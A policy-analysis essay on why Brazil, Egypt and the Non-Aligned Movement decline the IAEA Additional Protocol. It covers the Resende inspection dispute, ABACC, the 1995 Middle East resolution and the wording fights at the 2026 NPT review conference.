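The strongest sign of another motive came from a dispute that began in April 2004 at a new uranium-enrichment plant in Resende. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* reports that Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors look at all of the plant's components, citing industrial secrets. The plant used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium needed for fuel from the heavier kind.

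Both sides had reasonable arguments. Inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves an enrichment plant without seeing the centrifuges, but seeing the equipment makes it harder for anyone to divert material unnoticed. An indiscreet inspector who saw the centrifuges could also reveal something to a competitor about how they work.

Resende fell under Brazil's existing safeguards agreement, so Brazil could not refuse to have it inspected, whether or not it signed the Additional Protocol. Roberto Abdenur, the Brazilian ambassador in Washington, accepted this. According to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's Ambassador Discusses Nonproliferation* (2004), he said the question was how inspectors would apply safeguards there, and that they had to do so in a way that protected Brazil's commercial secrets.

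The two matters were politically linked. The Bush administration wanted to limit the spread of enrichment technology and was urging countries to accept the Protocol, but Brazil had turned down American suggestions that it do so. Abdenur said in May 2004 that his government had never ruled out a Protocol and was carefully reviewing the idea. He called it a good agreement, but not "one-size-fits-all", and wanted others to acknowledge Brazil's special situation as a country that had given up a nuclear weapons programme. He also complained that the nuclear-weapon states were neglecting Article VI, but he did not make disarmament a condition for signing.

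That history helps explain why the dispute attracted so much attention. Luis Bitencourt, who spoke alongside the ambassador, recalled that Brazil's military government had kept its nuclear intentions ambiguous in the 1980s and had never acknowledged a covert weapons programme. President Fernando Collor de Mello ended the ambiguity in the early 1990s. Bitencourt thought that some Brazilians resented having the question reopened after their country had done so much to settle it. A foreign official could instead conclude that a country that once hid a programme is an obvious candidate for an agreement designed to find hidden ones.

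The dispute ended with the Resende plant under inspection. By 2015 the plant was fully operational and all 25 of Brazil's nuclear facilities were under safeguards, including an enrichment laboratory and a pilot enrichment plant on military sites. Inspectors made about 60 visits a year. Brazil did not describe how much of the centrifuges they may see, but it still claimed a right to protect "proprietary and commercial information".

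Brazil and the IAEA found a way to inspect the Resende plant without any movement on disarmament. This suggests that secrecy was a real concern and that inspectors could do their job despite it. But it is only indirect evidence about the Protocol, because Brazil was bargaining over how to carry out an obligation it already had.

### Two sets of inspectors

When others press it to accept the Protocol, Brazil points to the inspections it already receives. In July 1991, seven years before Brazil joined the NPT, Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that they did. ABACC runs a common accounting system for all nuclear material in the two countries and sends inspectors from each to sites in the other.

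The same year, the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA concluded the Quadripartite Agreement, which placed all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards too. It now serves as the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the NPT requires of them. Brazil therefore had comprehensive safeguards inspections before it joined the treaty.

Brazil and Argentina are neighbours and were once rivals in nuclear technology, so they have a motive to watch each other that international civil servants lack. In *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, the nuclear policy researcher Kassenova (2016) considers ABACC indispensable to confidence in the two programmes. She also thinks the arrangement has limits. One that bears directly on the Protocol is that ABACC has no authority to verify that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. It duplicates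 the IAEA's work on declared material, so both agencies can check the same plant while neither is equipped to look for undeclared ones.

| Question | Under the Quadripartite Agreement | With an Additional Protocol as well |
|---|---|---|
| Is the uranium at Resende all accounted for? | ABACC and the IAEA both check | No great change |
| Who makes centrifuge parts, and on what scale? | Brazil need not report a factory that holds no nuclear material | Brazil declares the factories and the scale of their output |
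| What are the uranium mines doing? | Routine safeguards do not cover them | Brazil declares them |
| What is in a building away from the declared sites? | The IAEA would need a special inspection | The IAEA can ask to visit at 24 hours' notice if it has a question to resolve |
| What can the IAEA conclude? | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | After evaluating the whole country, that all nuclear material did |

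In 2026 Brazil cited the IAEA's consistent finding that no "declared nuclear material" had been diverted, but that finding does not cover undeclared material.

Brazil argues that efforts to strengthen safeguards must take account of existing arrangements that already give credible assurances. This is a good answer to the charge that Brazil escapes scrutiny, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes some allowance for ABACC in one of its export rules. But most of what the Protocol would add is outside ABACC's work, so the argument is weaker against the claim that the Protocol would add something. The declaration about factories is probably the most sensitive item in the table for Brazil, which builds its own centrifuges.

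### Fuel for a submarine

Nuclear submarine fuel is hard to inspect even when a state is acting in good faith. Inspectors normally verify fuel by counting and measuring it on site, which they can't do while it is inside the reactor of a submarine submerged in the Atlantic for weeks. A navy will also want to keep the reactor's design and the submarine's movements secret.

The NPT does not forbid nuclear propulsion, and Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement provides for special procedures for the material involved. When Kassenova wrote in 2016, nobody had devised such procedures for a non-nuclear-weapon state. She expected a corruption investigation into several large contractors to delay construction and so postpone the problem.

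Brazil says it has consulted the IAEA and ABACC regularly since 2022 on the procedures, which are meant to let the IAEA confirm that nobody has diverted the fuel while the navy keeps its technical and operational secrets. It also says that senior officials from both agencies have visited the relevant facilities, and that the IAEA's Board has received regular progress reports and made them public at Brazil's request. In May 2026, Brazil said the parties were still developing the procedures.

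Brazil also says that the submarine poses no proliferation risk because it will carry only conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. The fuel does reduce the risk, since it would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. Inspectors might notice that enrichment at a declared plant, but without an Additional Protocol they would probably miss it at a secret one. The submarine therefore gives other governments a stronger reason to want Brazil to accept a Protocol.

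It may also give Brazil a stronger reason to refuse, since an Additional Protocol would require it to declare more of the research, manufacturing and planning behind the fuel.

### Which explanation fits best

One reason to take Brazil's principle seriously is that governments of different parties have linked nonproliferation to disarmament since 1998. Another is that the 2008 condition appeared in a planning document for Brazil's own armed forces, where the government had less reason to flatter foreign opinion than in a speech at the UN.

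Brazil has accepted other nuclear commitments while disarmament stalled. It ratified the test-ban treaty in July 1998. In 2015 it reported that it was preparing to put stricter rules on the physical protection of nuclear material to its legislature, while complaining that nuclear security would remain precarious until disarmament. The test ban binds the nuclear-weapon states as well, whereas the 2008 condition, as Brazil restated it, concerns new restrictions on states without nuclear weapons. A government that objects to unequal rules could consistently accept the test ban and refuse the Protocol, whose measures are compulsory for Brazil and optional for the United States.

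Brazil has some grounds for feeling unequally treated. India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, obtained a much lighter Additional Protocol in 2009. Kassenova notes that it leaves out nuclear imports, uranium production and research on the fuel cycle, and gives inspectors no access to undeclared sites. (India had made fewer promises than Brazil to begin with, so there was less for inspectors to verify, but this is unlikely to console anyone in Brasília.)

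The main objection to explaining Brazil's refusal as a matter of principle is that disarmament does not seem to be Brazil's main worry. Kassenova finds that Brazil and Argentina are both more concerned that rich countries might use nonproliferation as a reason to deny technology to developing ones. They remember the 1970s and 1980s, when the United States pressed suppliers to limit nuclear cooperation with other countries. Abdenur's remarks in 2004 also support this objection. If his government could seriously review a Protocol while it believed the nuclear-weapon states were backsliding, disarmament was not yet a strict condition.

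Brazil's conduct at Resende supports the explanation that it refused the Protocol to protect trade secrets. It accepted months of bad publicity and suspicion rather than open its centrifuges to full view, and it did not need to invoke disarmament to do so. However, the model Protocol allows "managed access", under which a state can shield commercially sensitive details from inspectors, and many countries with advanced nuclear industries have accepted those terms. A Protocol would still reach workshops and laboratories that the Resende arrangement never covered, so Brazil could reasonably think its secrets would be less safe. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the secrets are worth, because Brazil would have to reveal them first.

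The submarine explains less of Brazil's refusal than one might expect. The strongest evidence for a link is the layout of the 2008 strategy, where the first nuclear task is to complete the fuel cycle for the submarine and the refusal of additions to the NPT comes at the end of the same passage. But a Protocol would not stop Brazil from building the submarine. Refusing one may spare the navy some awkward declarations, but Brazil still has to go through the main negotiation, in which it must agree special procedures with the IAEA.

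The remaining reasons, autonomy and status, probably explain the most. Costa, in a study of nuclear diplomacy between 1995 and 2008, finds that Brazil began to prioritize technological autonomy and international standing in the 2000s. In the 2008 strategy, the refusal comes immediately after a promise to keep open the country's path to developing its own nuclear technology. The submarine matters for the same reason. Böhlke, in a book based on a study for a senior diplomats' course, presents it as Brazil's entry into the small group of countries able to design, build and operate such vessels.

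A dispute at the IAEA in 2012 and 2013 fits this reading. Member states argued about the "state-level concept", the idea that inspectors should use all available information to evaluate a country as a whole instead of facility by facility. Brazil worried about subjective judgments, such as how cooperative a government was, and about the use of information from third parties. After long consultations, the IAEA's staff confirmed that the concept would create no new obligations and would not substitute for the Protocol. Kassenova reports that this relieved Brazil's main concerns, and Brazilian diplomats praised the way the IAEA had consulted them. Brazil had wanted a limit on what the IAEA could demand, and it got one that did not depend on disarmament.

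Autonomy is weak as an explanation because it could explain almost any decision. It would have explained a decision to accept the Protocol equally well, if Brazil had thought that showing its nuclear program was peaceful would bring it more technology. Costa also finds that Argentina cared more about access to foreign markets in those years but still rejected the Protocol, so a desire for autonomy can't be the only reason a state might refuse.

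These motives are compatible. A government that prizes its own technology will value secrecy about centrifuges, want the submarine, and resent rules that bind only countries like itself. In terms of the model in the previous section, Brazil looks most like a state that finds the Protocol burdensome and also dislikes giving more while others give nothing. Brazil shows little sign of the leverage motive. In its reports and statements, it argues at length that the nuclear-weapon states ought to disarm, but it does not predict that they will do so to get Brazil to accept the Protocol, and it would be surprising if they did.

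### Whether Argentina will move first

The joint position with Argentina helps Brazil present its arrangements as a regional system that the two countries chose together. Argentina has always had somewhat less reason to refuse the Protocol. Its nuclear industry depends more on exports, and customers and their governments may find a supplier more reassuring if its country has accepted the Protocol.

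The question of whether Argentina would adopt a Protocol without Brazil came up after President Mauricio Macri took office in late 2015. According to Kassenova, his key advisers thought a Protocol would serve Argentina's interests. The Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and foreign policy specialists, replied in March 2016 that going ahead without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built over 25 years. That seems too strong, since an Argentine Protocol would not by itself cancel ABACC or the Quadripartite Agreement, though it would end the practice of deciding such things together. Kassenova thought Argentina would much prefer a joint decision, but she did not rule out its moving first. Macri's government left Argentina's position unchanged.

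President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, has moved Argentina much closer to the United States. IntelliNews' *Russia-Argentina nuclear cooperation grinds to halt as Milei pivots to US* (2026) reports that, according to Russia's ambassador in Buenos Aires, Russia and Argentina were not currently cooperating on civil nuclear projects. Milei's government is also promoting nuclear exports and foreign investment.

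The United States will soon have a chance to ask for something in return, because its nuclear cooperation agreement with Argentina expires in 2027. The two governments prepared for its renewal at a committee meeting in February 2026, emphasizing safeguards and IAEA oversight, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Nuclear Industry Courts U.S. Investment at New York Summit*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Argentina hosts first SMR workshop* confirms that they plan to conclude a successor agreement.

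There is little evidence that this is changing Argentina's position on the Protocol itself. In Cancillería Argentina's *Joint Statement Following 19th Meeting US Argentina Joint Standing Committee*, the two governments reaffirmed the NPT and stressed the importance of effective IAEA safeguards, which Brazil would also say it supports. In March 2026, the IAEA still listed the Quadripartite Agreement among Argentina's agreements. Argentina could now plausibly accept a Protocol in exchange for trade and investment, but it is still some way from deciding to do so.

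If Argentina did accept the Protocol, Brazil could no longer cite a shared regional choice, and Argentina might receive the IAEA's broader conclusion while Brazil went without. Brazil would find it harder to keep refusing, even though no nuclear arsenal had changed. It might then follow Argentina, perhaps after negotiating some acknowledgement of ABACC. It might equally decide that a Protocol obtained under American pressure was exactly what it had been resisting since the 1970s.

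## Egypt's refusal and the question of Israel

Egypt also refuses the Additional Protocol, but its main condition concerns neighbouring Israel, which has never joined the NPT. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though outsiders generally assume it does.

Deputy foreign minister Ramzy Ezzedine Ramzy stated Egypt's refusal publicly in a speech to the Egyptian Council on Foreign Affairs, probably in late 2007. The press reports are undated but place the speech a month after a Saudi proposal for shared uranium enrichment. According to AP's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*, he said Egypt would not sign because the Protocol is voluntary. He added that Egypt "will not accept any additional commitment" while Israel chose to stay outside the NPT.

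Ramzy also objected that fuel exporters wanted buyers to promise not to enrich uranium, which Egypt thought would leave developing countries permanently dependent. The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt won't sign UN nuclear watchdog protocols* adds his warning that some countries were trying to make the Protocol a condition of supply. He did not mention the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states in either account.

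In 2024 Egypt accused the five nuclear-weapon states of "procrastination" over Article VI, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt*. But it usually points to Israel when explaining why it will accept no more inspections. Krepon, an American arms control analyst, reported in 2010 that Egypt called its refusal a "matter of principle" and would take on greater responsibilities only when Israel did.

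This condition is much clearer than Brazil's, because anyone can see whether Israel has joined the NPT. However, the governments that ask Egypt to accept the Protocol cannot meet Egypt's condition themselves and can only try to persuade Israel to do so.

### What Egypt got for the extension in 1995

Egypt signed the NPT in 1968. In 1974, with Iran's backing, it first proposed at the UN that the Middle East be free of nuclear weapons. It ratified the NPT only in 1981. Egyptian diplomats later recalled, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Walkout* (2013), that Egypt declared at the time that the treaty would be in its interest if it curbed the spread of nuclear weapons in the Middle East.

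Egypt had its best opportunity to bargain in 1995, when the parties had to decide how long to extend the treaty. By late 1994 Egypt had announced that it would not support an indefinite extension unless Israel signed. According to the Washington Institute's *President Mubarak's Visit and the Middle East Nuclear Debate* (1995), US officials responded by pressing Egypt not to rally the Arab League, lobbying Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states, and urging Israel to offer Egypt a "statement of intent".

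Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, reportedly offered to discuss a zone free of weapons of mass destruction about two years after a comprehensive peace, which had to include Iran and Iraq. Once the zone existed, Israel would consider joining the NPT. Egypt wanted the discussions to start immediately, and the two sides had not agreed by April.

Egypt did not get Israel's signature. It got the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Resolution on the Middle East* (1995), in which the parties:

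- called on every Middle Eastern state outside the NPT, "without exception", to join as soon as possible and accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities
- called on all states in the region to take practical steps towards a verifiable zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them
- called on all NPT parties, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, to exert their "utmost efforts" to ensure the zone's early establishment

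The resolution does not name Israel or set a deadline. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), its sponsors were Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the NPT's depositaries, which keep the treaty's official documents. The conference adopted it without a vote on 11 May 1995, at the same meeting where it extended the treaty. Jordan supported the resolution but regretted that it did not call on Israel by name. Syria said it could not agree to the resolution or the extension unless Israel joined the NPT, but it did not force a vote.

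It's unclear how much Egypt's consent mattered. The Washington Institute said an indefinite extension needed at least 87 votes, and 111 states had sponsored a proposal for one, so the United States and its allies could probably have won without Egypt. Misher, in *Egyptian Nuclear Leadership*, nevertheless credits Egypt with leading fourteen Arab states in resisting the extension and forcing the depositaries to compromise. Both accounts can be true if the depositaries wanted to avoid a divisive vote, since a promise to make an effort was a fairly small concession.

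Egypt also had to fulfill its side of the bargain first, and the NPT's extension was permanent. According to *The NPT's "unacceptable and continuous failure"* (Johnson, 2013), Egypt then persuaded the remaining Arab states to join the treaty. The zone had no deadline and, thirty years later, still does not exist.

### The 2012 conference and the walkout

Egypt spent the next fifteen years getting other governments to repeat the promise. Before the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states tried to distance themselves from the resolution. Egypt responded, according to Misher, by deadlocking all three preparatory meetings. The conference's final document reaffirmed the resolution and named Israel as the only state in the region still outside the treaty. In 2005, Egypt refused to accept an agenda that left out the earlier agreements. Johnson thinks other governments unfairly blamed Egypt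 for the failure of that year's review conference.

The 2010 review conference produced a more concrete result. Egypt, then speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, had proposed six steps, including national reports on Israel's nuclear programme, a standing committee, and a conference on the zone in 2011. The parties agreed that the UN secretary-general and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution would convene a conference in 2012, with all the states of the Middle East attending. In the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010), they also agreed that the 1995 resolution was part of the basis for the indefinite extension and "remains valid until the goals and objectives are achieved".

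The conveners took almost 17 months to choose a host country and appoint a facilitator, the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava. Laajava held more than 300 consultations, but on 23 November 2012 the conveners postponed the conference without setting a new date. The United States cited conditions in the region and disagreements on "core issues".

*Egypt Protests Inaction on WMD Meeting* (Taylor and Davenport, 2013) reports that every country in the region except Israel had said it would attend the conference, though some observers suspected that Iran agreed only after learning that it had been postponed. A former member of Israel's parliament said that Israel wanted assurances that "core regional security issues" would be on the agenda. He also blamed the Arab League, which would let Israel join informal talks on the agenda only if it first agreed to attend the conference. Israel refused to commit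 first for much the same reason that Egypt now regretted having done so.

On 29 April 2013, Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in Geneva for the 2015 review conference. Its leader, Hisham Badr, told the other parties that "we cannot wait forever". He also said they could not keep agreeing on outcomes nobody implemented and still expect Egypt to "abide by the concessions we gave".

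Badr could have been hinting that Egypt might leave the NPT, but Egypt stayed in the treaty and kept accepting inspections. It withheld only its attendance at the last few days of a two-week meeting. An Egyptian official said afterwards that more Arab states might boycott the following year's meeting.

The walkout drew attention but achieved little else. The American delegate called the missed conference a "major disappointment" and denied that postponing it breached the 2010 plan. When Laajava visited Cairo in June, he offered further unofficial consultations but no clear date, according to the Palestine-Israel Journal. Some delegates in Geneva had remarked that Egypt was only one state. A walkout by the whole Arab group would have been harder to dismiss, but Egypt did not ask the other members to join.

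The 2015 review conference failed over the same issue. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States, which blocked consensus over a proposal for a conference on the zone. In 2010 the promise of such a conference had helped the parties reach agreement. In 2015 the United States chose to have no final document rather than accept the proposal, which limited what Egypt could get by making agreement at review conferences depend on the zone.

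### The UN conferences since 2019

Arab states then moved the issue to the UN General Assembly, where the United States has no veto. In 2018 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to convene a conference on the zone by 2019, and every year after that until it produced a treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes the Assembly's decision, which requires the conference to decide by consensus among the states of the region. Israel could therefore attend and block any decision.

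Israel has not attended. Twenty-three participants from the region attended the first session in November 2019. In a 2025 submission, Egypt reported that every state in the region except Israel took part in the first five sessions, and that every nuclear-weapon state except the United States attended as an observer. The participants have agreed on a political declaration, rules of procedure and a working committee, but not yet on a treaty. A seventh session was due in November 2026.

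According to the report of the second session, in 2021, participants debating how to verify the zone emphasised that the Additional Protocol is voluntary and that suppliers cannot make it a condition for nuclear technology. The zone they were discussing would include Israel. The report does not attribute the point to any one country, but it closely resembles Ramzy's. If Egypt holds this view, it might decline the Protocol even after Israel has met Egypt's condition in full.

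### Egypt's other unsigned and unratified treaties

Egypt has applied the same approach well beyond the Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists its position on the main agreements.

| Agreement | Purpose | Egypt's position |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Wider IAEA inspections | Not accepted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons, with inspections | Not signed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons | Signed 1972, not ratified |
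| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear tests | Signed 1996, not ratified |
| Treaty of Pelindaba | Makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone | Signed 1996, not ratified |

Mamdouh, in *Egypt and the WMDFZ in the Middle East*, writes that Egypt claims to be holding back its pending ratifications as leverage over Israel's refusal to join the NPT. Other governments have tried to persuade Egypt to join the Chemical Weapons Convention as a confidence-building measure. Egypt replies that it already contributes enough as a member of the NPT and a signatory of the other treaties.

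In 1992 Egypt organised an Arab League refusal to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention for as long as Israel stayed out of the NPT. The other members have since joined the convention, leaving Egypt to hold out alone, much as one would expect from the free-rider problem.

The test-ban treaty is the best evidence that Israel matters more to Egypt than disarmament by the five. It would restrict the nuclear-weapon states, and it was among the thirteen steps that Egypt and its partners in the New Agenda Coalition negotiated in 2000. It also cannot enter into force until a list of named countries has ratified it, including Egypt, which is therefore helping to hold up a disarmament measure that it campaigned for. Misher thinks this undermined the coalition. (Egypt's ratification would not be enough by itself, since the United States, China and Israel have not ratified either.)

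### Whose promise it was

Many people find it unfair to hold the NPT responsible for a country that never joined it. Israel took no part in the 1995 bargain, so could not have broken it. Krepon accepts that Egypt has "a legitimate beef", but in 2010 he worried that it would hold the treaty hostage to a non-member's behaviour. In 1995 Al Gore, then the US vice president, said that the treaty's extension should not depend on whether other countries joined. Canada argued in 2013 that outsiders should not impose a zone on the region, and that states there should not use it to single out one country.

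Egypt answers that the promise came from the treaty's sponsors. Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian ambassador to Washington, made this argument in *The Middle East and the NPT*, an interview with Nosenko (2026) during the 2026 review conference. He pointed out that the depositaries (the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom), not the Arab states, had sponsored the 1995 resolution, and said they had never seriously pursued it. On this view, Egypt's complaint is against those three states, which are all parties to the NPT and got the extension they wanted.

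This seems right as far as it goes, but the sponsors promised "utmost efforts", not a result. Israel's absence from the NPT does not show that they broke that promise, so Egypt has to show that they did not try. Laajava's 300 consultations count in their favour. But it is difficult to call their efforts "utmost" when Egypt says that the conveners postponed the 2012 conference without consulting the region, and the United States later stayed away from meetings where it only had to observe.

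The two sides also disagree about the order of events. Israel wants peace with its neighbours before it discusses giving up any weapons, while Egypt argues that arms control cannot wait for peace. In a paragraph of the 1995 resolution that the conference president amended just before its adoption, the parties recognised that the peace process, "as well as other efforts", contributes to a zone. Misher reads the resolution as tying Israel's accession to the peace process, but the text does not make peace a precondition.

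### What thirty years of withholding won

Egypt has won much diplomatic recognition for its complaint, including the 1995 resolution, two later reaffirmations, a facilitator and an annual UN conference. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference again adopted Egypt's resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, by 112 votes to none, according to Sada El-Balad's *انتصار دبلوماسي .. «الطاقة الذرية» تعتمد القرار المصري بشأن ضمانات المنشآت النووية* (2026). But Israel is still outside the NPT, and Peres's heavily conditional offer in 1995 may be the closest Egypt has come to changing Israeli policy.

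Nearly all of these gains came from withholding agreement at conferences. The United States wanted a smooth extension in 1995 and a successful review conference in 2010, and had to get each by a particular date. There is little sign that anyone made concessions to persuade Egypt to accept the Additional Protocol or sign the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Egypt's leverage is weak partly because Egypt must first get the United States to press Israel, and that pressure must then succeed. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Egypt's refusal raises the chance of serious American pressure by 10 percentage points, and that such pressure would raise the chance of Israel joining the NPT by 5 points. The refusal then raises the chance of Israel joining by π = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. Even if Egypt values Israel's accession at 100, its refusal is worth only 0.5 as leverage, and a very small penalty for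 refusing would outweigh it.

Something else must therefore explain Egypt's persistence. Misher reports that some critics see Egypt's principle as a "convenient cover". Deadlock would give Egypt an excuse to leave the NPT if it ever wanted nuclear weapons, and opposition to Israel supports its claim to lead the Arab world. Krepon suspected misdirection. He argued that the threat from Israel had not changed since the two countries made peace in 1979, and that Egypt had said little about Iraq, Iran and Syria, which had all sought the means to make nuclear weapons.

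Egypt may also have had something to hide. It admitted to the IAEA that it had failed to declare some experiments and nuclear material, including 67 kg of an imported uranium compound. According to the Jerusalem Post, the IAEA concluded in 2005 that the work was not aimed at weapons, but Misher notes that the source of some uranium particles remained unexplained. The Protocol would make it easier for inspectors to pursue such questions.

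Still, Egypt was calling for the zone decades before those findings, and its position survived the fall of President Mubarak in 2011 and the changes of government that followed. A sense of unfairness probably explains most of the refusal. Egypt gave up the nuclear option while Israel did not, and Egypt sees no reason to give up more. The wish for regional leadership may explain why it says so this often and this publicly.

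### The 2026 review conference and El Dabaa

Egypt wanted the 2026 review conference to reaffirm the 1995 resolution and agree on specific measures to carry it out, according to a summary in UNIDIR's *Middle East WMD-Free Zone Documents Depository*. The conference failed mainly because of a dispute over Iran. American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

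Egypt's foreign ministry responded on 26 May. According to Sada El-Balad's *مصر تعرب عن أسفها لعدم التوافق على وثيقة مؤتمر مراجعة* (2026), the ministry said the 1995 resolution remained in force as a central part of the deal that allowed the extension. It then called for the remaining states to join the NPT, particularly those in the Middle East, and only after that for the nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

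The attacks on Iran probably make it harder to persuade Egypt to accept the Protocol. An Egyptian official could now point out that Israel, which has not joined the NPT, bombed inspected facilities in Iran, a party to the treaty.

One might expect Egypt's new nuclear power plant to make it more willing to accept new nonproliferation obligations, since a country that buys reactors has to satisfy its suppliers. Russia is building four reactors at El Dabaa, on Egypt's Mediterranean coast, and began construction of the first in July 2022. World Nuclear News' *El Dabaa export loan ratified, as unit 4's core catcher installed* reports that a Russian state loan of $25 billion covers 85% of the cost.

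There is no public sign that the project has brought new pressure on Egypt to accept the Protocol. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, offered the agency's full support in December 2021, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA voices 'full' support to Egypt's Dabaa nuclear power plant* (2021). The Egyptian news agency MENA reports that he has since stressed that everything must be safe and secure in nonproliferation terms, which is much weaker than asking for a Protocol. Ramzy had feared that suppliers would insist on one, but Russia went ahead with the reactors and the loan while Egypt continued to refuse. Egypt loses very little by refusing as long as it can buy on those terms.

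## The Non-Aligned Movement at meetings that decide by consensus

Egypt faces few consequences for refusing the Additional Protocol, partly because the NPT's parties have never agreed that a state must have one. Egypt, Brazil and others work at NPT meetings to prevent such an agreement, and Egypt often works alongside the rest of the Non-Aligned Movement. The Movement can't make anyone disarm, but blocking a text takes much less power than enforcing one, and its members can keep the Protocol voluntary mostly by blocking texts.

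### How a voluntary measure could become the standard

A measure can become compulsory in practice without a treaty amendment. Suppose the parties agreed at one conference that the Protocol was important, at a later one that it was the standard for inspection, and at a third that Article III of the NPT called for that standard. A supplier could then cite these statements when refusing to sell a reactor to a state without a Protocol. Other governments could treat that state as falling short of the treaty, even though it had never accepted a new obligation.

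When a meeting decides by consensus, one determined objector can usually block a decision. In 2023 Russia and Iran objected even to a chair's factual summary of a preparatory meeting, and it stayed out of the official documents, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The IAEA's Board of Governors, by contrast, can decide by majority. Russia's delegate complained in 2026 that only 19 of the Board's 35 members had voted to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Russia and Iran then opposed copying that finding into an NPT document, which they could block because it required consensus.

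Repetition also helps the Movement, because once all the parties have accepted a phrase, delegates treat it as the default, and anyone who wants to change it has to explain why. The Movement prepares its phrases well before NPT meetings. Its leaders adopt a long document at each summit, and its diplomats then cite it at those meetings, as Indonesia did for the group in 2024, according to a United Nations meeting record. The Movement also submits papers on the same subjects year after year. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers* lists one called "Safeguards" from 2024, and another with the same title followed in 2025.

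In the earlier model, all this keeps down p, the penalty for refusing. It does not depend on a belief that refusing will bring disarmament closer. It also largely avoids the free-rider problem, because a member that already has a Protocol loses nothing by defending the right of others to go without one.

### What the Movement asked for in 2025

The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties set out the Movement's position in two papers for a preparatory meeting in April 2025, *Safeguards* (2025) and *Verification* (2025). Neither mentions the Additional Protocol by name. *Safeguards* refers to "voluntary confidence-building measures", which "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". It adds that any additional measures must not affect the rights of states that have already renounced nuclear weapons.

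The vagueness is probably deliberate, because many members have a Protocol. Canada said in May 2026 that 142 NPT parties had one, which leaves 49 without. Even if all 49 belonged to the Movement, about 70 of its roughly 120 members would still have accepted one. Those members could hardly sign a paper that attacked the Protocol, but they can agree that no state should be forced to accept it.

The Movement wrote that nonproliferation efforts "must be parallel to simultaneous efforts aiming at nuclear disarmament". This is milder than Brazil's old condition, because it calls for both to happen together rather than for progress on disarmament first. The Movement did not tell its members to refuse the Protocol until disarmament progressed, or promise that they would accept it afterwards. The papers therefore support a state that wants to withhold, without committing any state to do so.

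The Movement also wants the five nuclear-weapon states to accept "full-scope safeguards", meaning IAEA inspection of all their nuclear facilities. It wants inspectors to check that the five are not passing nuclear help to states outside the treaty, to collect "baseline data" (a starting count from which later cuts could be measured), and to prevent any further material from going into weapons. Inspectors could not confirm that all the material is in peaceful use, as they do elsewhere, because these governments openly keep some of it in warheads.

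In the verification paper, the Movement went further and proposed:

- a standing committee to monitor and verify the disarmament steps of the nuclear-weapon states
- legally binding arrangements to verify the removal of fissile material from weapons
- an international mechanism, mandatory for the five, to monitor their promise to declare surplus weapons material to the IAEA

One could object that the Movement wants voluntary measures to stay voluntary for its own members but become mandatory for the five nuclear-weapon states. The Movement could reply that its members already accept compulsory inspection and the five do not, so it is asking for more equal treatment. This is mostly a claim about reciprocity, and it gives the Movement little leverage because the five can reject full inspection and still benefit from the inspections that everyone else accepts.

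### The fight over one word

The agreed wording on the Protocol has changed slowly. By the Movement's account, the 2000 review conference treated universal comprehensive safeguards as a main objective for strengthening verification. The Movement still cites this because it concerns the older agreements that the NPT requires. In 2010 the parties encouraged every state to conclude a Protocol but called doing so a "sovereign decision".

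Action 30 of the 2010 action plan matters more for linkage. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group in 2026, quoted its provision that comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocols should apply universally once states have completely eliminated nuclear weapons. The parties probably meant that the five nuclear-weapon states should then follow the same rules as everyone else, because the first part of the action concerns wider inspection of those states' civilian plants. A government could read the provision as permission to wait for complete disarmament, but it does not excuse other states in the meantime.

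Delegates reopened the wording in 2026. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft on 6 May. The United Nations' *Main Committee II* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a debate the following week, shows that Viet had described joining the Protocol as a sovereign decision. Brazil and Argentina asked him to add "voluntary", and the Arab Group wanted a similar change. He had added the word by the second revision, but Japan, France and Australia then asked him to remove it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), a similar transcript from 18 May.

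France and Australia called "voluntary" redundant beside "sovereign", but the word probably adds something, since the dispute over it has lasted so long. "Sovereign" only identifies who decides. Joining the NPT is also a sovereign decision, and most governments still think that every state ought to join. "Voluntary" suggests that a state can decide against the Protocol without having to explain why.

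Other phrases caused similar trouble:

| Wording in the 2026 drafts | Changes that delegates wanted | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreements give a "limited level of assurance" that a state has no undeclared material | Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Arab Group: delete it | Whether a state with only the older agreement looks deficient |
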